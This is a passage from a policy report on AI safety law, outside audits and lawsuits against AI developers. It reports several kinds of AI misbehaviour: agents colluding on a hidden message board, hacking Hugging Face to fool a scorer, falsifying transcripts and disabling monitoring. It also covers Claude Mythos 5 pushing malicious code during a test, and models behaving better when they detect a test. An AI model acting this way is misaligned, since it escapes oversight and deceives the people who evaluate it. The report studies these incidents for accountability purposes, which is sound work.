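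The institute found that all five companies published fuller frameworks, either new or updated, as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law made companies write more, although the EU's rules may have had as much influence as California's. But the reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical risk thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of a risk threshold to the decision to release a model.

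Anthropic supported SB 53. When it announced its framework for complying with the law in December 2025, it said that developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. That framework is separate from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which refers readers to other documents for legal requirements. A developer can therefore put commitments that the state can enforce in one document and more ambitious ones in another. The state could still act on a materially false statement about catastrophic risk in either document, but missing a goal that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not break the law.

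Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the evidence points to causes other than the threat of enforcement. The person who led the rewrite had been arguing for it for about a year, since before California passed the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

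The dispute shows how published promises help outsiders, since the Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against the company's own text. But OpenAI's reply relied on the kind of vague wording that SB 53 encourages, and no independent auditor was required to decide which reading was right. The advocacy group ARI had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), where it expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

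### Whether staff, investors and customers reward safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks staff are an important part of the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

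This mechanism is plausible, and Amodei is in a position to see it. But the essay calls the practice only "X" and doesn't name a company that adopted it, so nobody else can check the account. Amodei also has an interest in the conclusion, because Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by its influence on rivals. The essay acknowledges that a company does the most to raise rivals' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

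Staff can also punish a company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in autumn 2026, and that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company. Some of them argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

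Anthropic responded to some of this criticism on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, a much shorter wait than the perhaps 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the industry. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as unrealistic and undesirable.

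The critics may have influenced these decisions, which would be evidence that current and former staff can make a company more careful. However, the company that faced the protest also had the highest grade in the safety index. A developer that publishes more and presents itself as responsible gives critics more claims to hold it to, while a less open rival may escape the same attention.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is the most direct evidence that investors might reward caution, but it is weak. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, as rivals do in Ding's model of safety warnings. A researcher would need many such announcements,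 by several companies, to tell whether investors were rewarding safety or capability.

In the clearest case of a customer responding to a developer's safeguards, the developer lost business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Rivals did follow one another in this case, but in loosening restrictions that limited sales to a large customer.

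Evidence about ordinary business customers is scarce. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* advises companies that use AI models to consider procedures for reviewing developers' transparency reports. Some may do so, but this advice doesn't show that any buyer has chosen a model because of such a report. In the two-developer game described earlier, the safe developer needs to keep only a little under half the market, but nobody has measured how much of the real market would insist on safety.

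### A public ranking of models

Customers might respond more readily to a simple comparison than to long reports. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The tracker measures model behavior, which the institute's grades do not cover and which is closer to what a buyer needs to know. Gray Swan runs the same tests on each developer's models and keeps the questions private, so a developer cannot easily train a model to pass them.

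One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The technology press reported the result within days, for example in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

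The results also show why a single grade for each company can mislead buyers. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C, but two of the company's models could pose very different risks to a customer. A company that wanted to look safe could promote its best model while most of its customers used a cheaper, less reliable one.

Gray Swan also tests how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards. Individual attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and about 95% of the time against Neon. The per-attempt rates don't account for the possibility that a developer might detect the attacker and close the account.

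The tracker is too new to have changed what companies do. If it starts a race to the top, the developers with the worst scores should improve faster after December 2026 than they did before. They should also improve on related behaviour for which Gray Swan does not publish results, since improvement only on the published tests would suggest that they were trying only to raise their scores. Researchers could then check whether the models that scored well gained customers, after allowing for differences in price and capability.

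### Law, publicity and competition changed together

The delays of autumn 2026 look like one rival following another. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. Earlier in the year, both had endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if other developers in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Each then delayed training without such an agreement. In mid-September, more than two months before Anthropic's announcement, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) had already described the major AI companies' agreement on slowing down as a rare moment.

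Their reasons differed, however. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI acted after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. But both also faced calls for new restrictions, with control of Congress about to change. Either might have delayed even if the other had not.

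Other pressures on AI companies also changed in 2026. SB 53 took effect in January, and in June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots increased. A company that became more careful that year could have been responding to any of these pressures or to what its own models had begun to do.

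Comparing companies inside and outside the reach of American law does not settle the matter. Of the five American companies in the safety index, one improved its grade between December 2025 and July 2026, two fell and two stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies, two fell and one stayed the same. All five American companies have a framework and none of the Chinese companies does, but that difference existed before SB 53, and Chinese developers work under a different regulatory system.

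New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and covers largely the same companies, so it will not provide a better test. A fairer test, like the one in Johnson's study of workplace fines, would compare similar developers just above and just below a threshold, in this case SB 53's $500 million in revenue. But very few companies train frontier models and have revenue close to that figure.

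## What outside assessments of frontier AI have been able to check

A court that gives a developer credit for a certificate relies on what the verifier could examine. The certificate could cover whether the company followed its own framework, what its model can do, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the freight company's case, a compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the hacking tests it had promised. A tester would check whether the model could write an advanced worm and how easily a criminal could get around its safeguards. Someone judging the remaining risk would ask whether the developer should have released the model, which is close to the question a jury has to answer.

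Outside assessors have the most experience testing models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most outside assessments measured a model's capabilities or, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. Few examined safeguards or how a company manages risk. Compliance auditing is easier in principle, because accountants have long compared companies' records with their promises. However, Illinois will not require it of AI developers until 2028.

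Judging the remaining risk is the least developed task. A tester can report that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking exercises, but nobody has a reliable way to turn that figure into a yearly probability of disaster. The FRONTIER Act would call for an IVO to weigh such a probability against the model's benefits.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels to show readers how far they can trust an audit. Its cost estimates are very rough.

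| Level | Length | Typical access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
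| 3, high | Several years | Every model and its training data, with authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, the paper described level 1 as achievable and projected that level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. It said level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but described both dates as uncertain. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

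An auditor at level 1 takes most of the company's statements at face value, and one at level 2 still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. That may be good enough for a customer choosing a model, but it is much less safe if the certificate would block a lawsuit worth billions of dollars, because that protection gives the developer a reason to deceive the auditor. PIP, for example, hid its industrial silicone from a certifier for years. The audits that are feasible today are therefore much better suited to the rule in California's SB 813, which treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive, than to an immunity.

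The paper also warns that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company. A developer might submit its safest model while running a more dangerous one internally, or connect an approved model to new tools a week later. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This is sensible, but lawyers could then dispute whether a finding had lapsed. Under the first version of SB 813, for example, the freight company could have claimed that a routine update had already voided the developer's certificate.

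The paper recommends a "safe harbor" for auditors and safety researchers acting in good faith, but not for developers. Auditors and researchers would be protected only if they followed established best practice, and the protection should not leave a gap in liability. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which would protect even a careless IVO from victims' lawsuits.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct or promote assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But Ball and Weil, who disagree about liability shields, also contributed.

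### How developers use outside assessors

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its member companies ask of outsiders. Some assessors confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or following the argument from the results to the decision to release. Others test the model with their own methods, including attempts to defeat its safeguards. Developers also hire outsiders for expertise or staff they lack.

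An outside expert who designs a biology test because the developer has no biologist is helping with the developer's work rather than verifying it. A large developer could therefore use outside evaluators only as extra staff and still truthfully state in its SB 53 transparency report that they took part.

Rerunning a developer's test is most useful when the result was surprising or just below a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders often discover errors in how the developer ran a test, or find that small changes in wording alter the result. But to rerun a test, they need a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, which developers may regard as secret.

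The Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing* differ mainly over who controls the assessment. The Forum describes developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how much to show them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to set their own criteria and investigate any concerns. The Forum concedes that assessors have no common technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare. In court, each side might find a competent assessor whose methods favoured it.

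### What outside testers have found

Government bodies have done some of the most useful testing, at public expense but with the developers' cooperation. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before and after release and shares its findings with developers, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. By December 2025 its staff had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture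 yet*, a British government announcement, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. A jury could use such a measurement to compare developers' safeguards, but it would still have to decide how many hours were enough.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version. The case shows that an assessor can reach an unwelcome verdict and that a developer may publish it. Apollo's advice concerned the early version, so it is not evidence that the released model was unsafe.

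METR has tested a company's defences as well as its models. It reports that in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is clear evidence that an outsider can find vulnerabilities a well-resourced developer has missed.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's judgements about remaining risk. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this much material, a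 reviewer can find weak steps in an argument, but the reviewer starts from the developer's own case and may not learn about evidence the developer left out.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, so a harsh review would not cost it a fee. But developers give it access and free use of their models, and it could lose that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

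### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside investigation so far concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. The investigators spent six days there over three visits and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

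They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents took part.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some had falsified small parts of their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got their answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

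It is unclear how much of this OpenAI already knew, since its own investigation was running at the same time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had described the message board at a conference on 5 August, three weeks before METR published. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Even where the investigators only confirmed OpenAI's findings, their confirmation was useful because the company had an obvious reason to play down the incident.

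The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them complete records. For their first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them a much larger one covering agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Based on the results, they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over all its test results or incident reports.

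The investigation had severe limits, however. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, none of which covered whether its safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether its planned remedies would work. It also restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the prototype from its own researchers too.

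OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

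In the LessWrong discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic argues that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI controlled the text and could refuse the investigators access next time. Others reply that OpenAI invited them back twice, and that their report is much better than having only the company's account. The critic is right about independence, but the report's detailed findings and stated limits still make it useful evidence.

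In a lawsuit, the report would help a jury understand what the agents did. It would be little help in deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because the investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. A certificate for OpenAI's public products would not have settled that question either, since OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype.

While the attack was under way, an auditor would also have found no record of it in OpenAI's incident log, because the company did not yet know about it. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They use this to argue for IVOs, which Freedman's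 organisation, Fathom, promotes. But an IVO that visited twice a year might also have missed the attacks, and would probably have needed the continuous monitoring of level 3 to catch them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a more modest proposal. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

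### When a model recognises a test

The main technical objection to certificates based on testing is that models often realise when they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a customer or a court can learn little from a good result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

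A model can identify a likely test without changing its behaviour, so the 96% figure does not show how misleading the results are. To get closer to an answer, Anthropic has looked for signs of test recognition inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these signs were connected to a specific choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

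A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a certificate required a cheating rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass the announced test and fail the unannounced one. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task.

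Expert assessors can disagree about whether a model has improved or has recognised that it was being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains this.

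A model's ability to tell when it is being tested hardly affects a compliance audit, which checks whether the company ran the tests it promised. It can distort a capability test if the model deliberately does badly. It most undermines judgements about remaining risk, because they depend on how the model will behave in ordinary use.

### How testers can respond

One reply is that a bad result still counts as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were not real, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. The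 agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored and still did real damage. A verifier can therefore be more confident in refusing a certificate based on a bad result than in granting one based on a good result.

Developers can also watch how models behave outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs other AI agents that search for misbehaviour. This evidence is more realistic than test results, but the developer holds it, so a verifier would need ongoing access to the company's records.

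Monitoring is getting harder too. A common method is to have one model read another's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such monitoring might change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

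The most practical way for a certificate to address this problem is to measure the effect, as peralice did. A verifier could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish both results. A court could give the test more weight if the results were similar, while a large gap would be a warning. The method fails if a model recognises the test even without the signs, so the verifier would need tasks that closely resemble real use.

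### Whether there are enough auditors

Only three people carried out the Hugging Face investigation. Many of the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A model from another developer might have been more trustworthy, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival.

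The supply of assessors is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, because a $1 million audit at level 2 would be a tiny share of what the largest developers spend on AI. Freedman and Hadfield think METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Both could be right, because a firm may employ good testers without having the facilities to test a dangerous model safely.

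The AISI incident shows how much those facilities matter. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. AISI has since stopped giving models that access by default and has improved its isolation and monitoring. If a government institute can make this mistake, a new private verifier could too, so a licensing body would have to inspect the verifier's security as well as its independence and methods.

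### Protecting secrets

The access that makes an audit trustworthy also makes a leak more damaging. An auditor at level 3 could see a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. The test environment should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that the developer cannot train its next model to pass them.

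Software could let an outside auditor test a developer's model while keeping both the tests and the model secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has worked with Anthropic and AISI on doing this with secure hardware. So far they have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

Developers could also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as European courts will presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The company could take the dispute to arbitration. The proposal would work only if the auditor could risk upsetting the company.

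Secrecy also affects what a jury can learn. A judge can order a developer to show an unredacted audit to the freight company's lawyers under a confidentiality order, but customers and rivals would still see only the public version. METR's statement about OpenAI's redactions is an easy partial remedy, since readers can learn from it whether the missing material would have changed the conclusions. They still have to trust the auditor's word, which is harder when the auditor relies on the developer to invite it back.

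## Lawsuits against AI developers and the insurance market

Plaintiffs are using developers' safety publications in court, mostly against OpenAI. Most of the private suits concern people who killed themselves or suffered serious psychological harm after long conversations with a chatbot. California's November 2026 suit is closer to the purpose of the disclosure laws, because it concerns experimental agents that escaped from a test and attacked other organisations' computers.

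| Case | Alleged harm | Main claims | Recent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A teenager's suicide | Strict liability, negligence, consumer protection | Settled, January 2026 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, including *Raine* | Suicides and psychological harm | Strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, consumer protection | Judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, August 2026 |
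| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A man's suicide after he killed his mother | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition | Judge refused to halt the case, April 2026 |
| Three Florida State University suits | A mass shooting by a ChatGPT user | Defective product, failure to warn | OpenAI sought dismissal, autumn 2026 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Harm to children and the same shooting | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Filed June 2026 |
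| Eight other states' suits | Harm to children, dangerous advice, false claims of safety | Mainly consumer protection | Filed October 2026 |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Cyberattacks by agents during testing | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Filed November 2026 |

The San Francisco court has put twelve of the ChatGPT cases before one judge. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) breaks down eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four allege that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits, filed in October, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group.

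### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her son's suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the federal judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

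Character.AI, its founders and Google then settled Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. As a result, no jury tested the claims and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI is contesting the same point in San Francisco, where it calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

If a court decides that ChatGPT is a product, California has two tests for whether its design is defective. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents allege this about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer's test results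 could help it prove this, even though proof that it had taken care would not be a defence.

Lawyers are also studying what AI executives say about their models. National Law Review quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. A developer could use that statement to argue that a plaintiff has not identified a safer design. The plaintiff could reply that the company sold a product it didn't understand.

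If the courts accept that ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on negligence, where evidence that a developer's care was verified is most useful. Plaintiffs could still win. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### When a user harms someone else

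The Florida State University cases are the closest to the freight company's, because the victims had not chosen to deal with OpenAI and a criminal did the damage. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

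If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that it owed no duty, the suits could end without anyone examining how carefully the company tested ChatGPT. In that case, a certificate would have added nothing to its defence. OpenAI's public warnings about misuse could still weaken the no-duty argument, though they do not show that this particular crime was foreseeable.

A company's legal position is weaker once it knows that a user is dangerous. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to give the victim's lawyers his chat logs. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI had suspended the account the day before the victim sued. Courts can therefore order precautions before the feared harm occurs, and a shield against damages would not necessarily prevent such orders.

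### California v. OpenAI

The state can pursue both of its claims without identifying an injured person. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Attorney General Rob Bonta can enforce it without proving that a particular customer lost money. Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

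The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored.

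The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The penalties would come to $400,000 if a judge counted 80 losses of control, or $500 million if the judge instead counted 100,000 people who received a misleading statement about safety.

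A California appeal court accepted the second way of counting in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The violations were counted by the number of deceptive communications. A developer could therefore owe much more in penalties for its statements about safety than for the incidents themselves.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. California used the same theory against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not want to extend the doctrine to products. OpenAI may argue that it has already dealt with the danger, but the state points to similar attacks that have come to light since July.

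OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a press statement that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first argument may not help much in court, because the tugboat case established that a whole industry can be careless. The second is the defence that supporters of disclosure have in mind.

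### How OpenAI's disclosures help the state

Bonta cites two of OpenAI's publications as evidence of what the company knew. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's figures for the number of agents involved match METR's, so the investigation that OpenAI invited seems to have helped the state describe what happened.

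California's suit also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state can therefore use a company's framework against it even in a suit under laws much older than SB 53.

The state also faults OpenAI for what it did not disclose. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted communications.

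The gap between 80 and 27 could have an innocent explanation, such as some incidents being trivial or the two counts using different definitions. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report all the incidents, since it treats a loss of control as reportable mainly when someone dies or is injured. But a company that publishes some incidents and describes itself as transparent invites readers to think the list is reasonably complete. Publishing all 80 would have weakened the state's evidence of deception, though it would also have given the state more evidence of danger.

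The eight states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They also cite its admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of agents. In the state suits, reassuring statements have been at least as much of a legal problem for OpenAI as candid ones. Researchers found the same pattern in shareholder litigation.

### Which claims a shield would have blocked

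Almost none of the liability shields proposed since 2025 would have applied to California's claims, even if they had all been law and OpenAI had met their conditions for ChatGPT.

| Shield | *California v. OpenAI* | A wrongful-death suit such as *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | No, because no customer misused the agents | Tort claims, if the court found that the user had misused ChatGPT |
| RISE Act | No, because no licensed professional was using the agents for a client | No, for the same reason |
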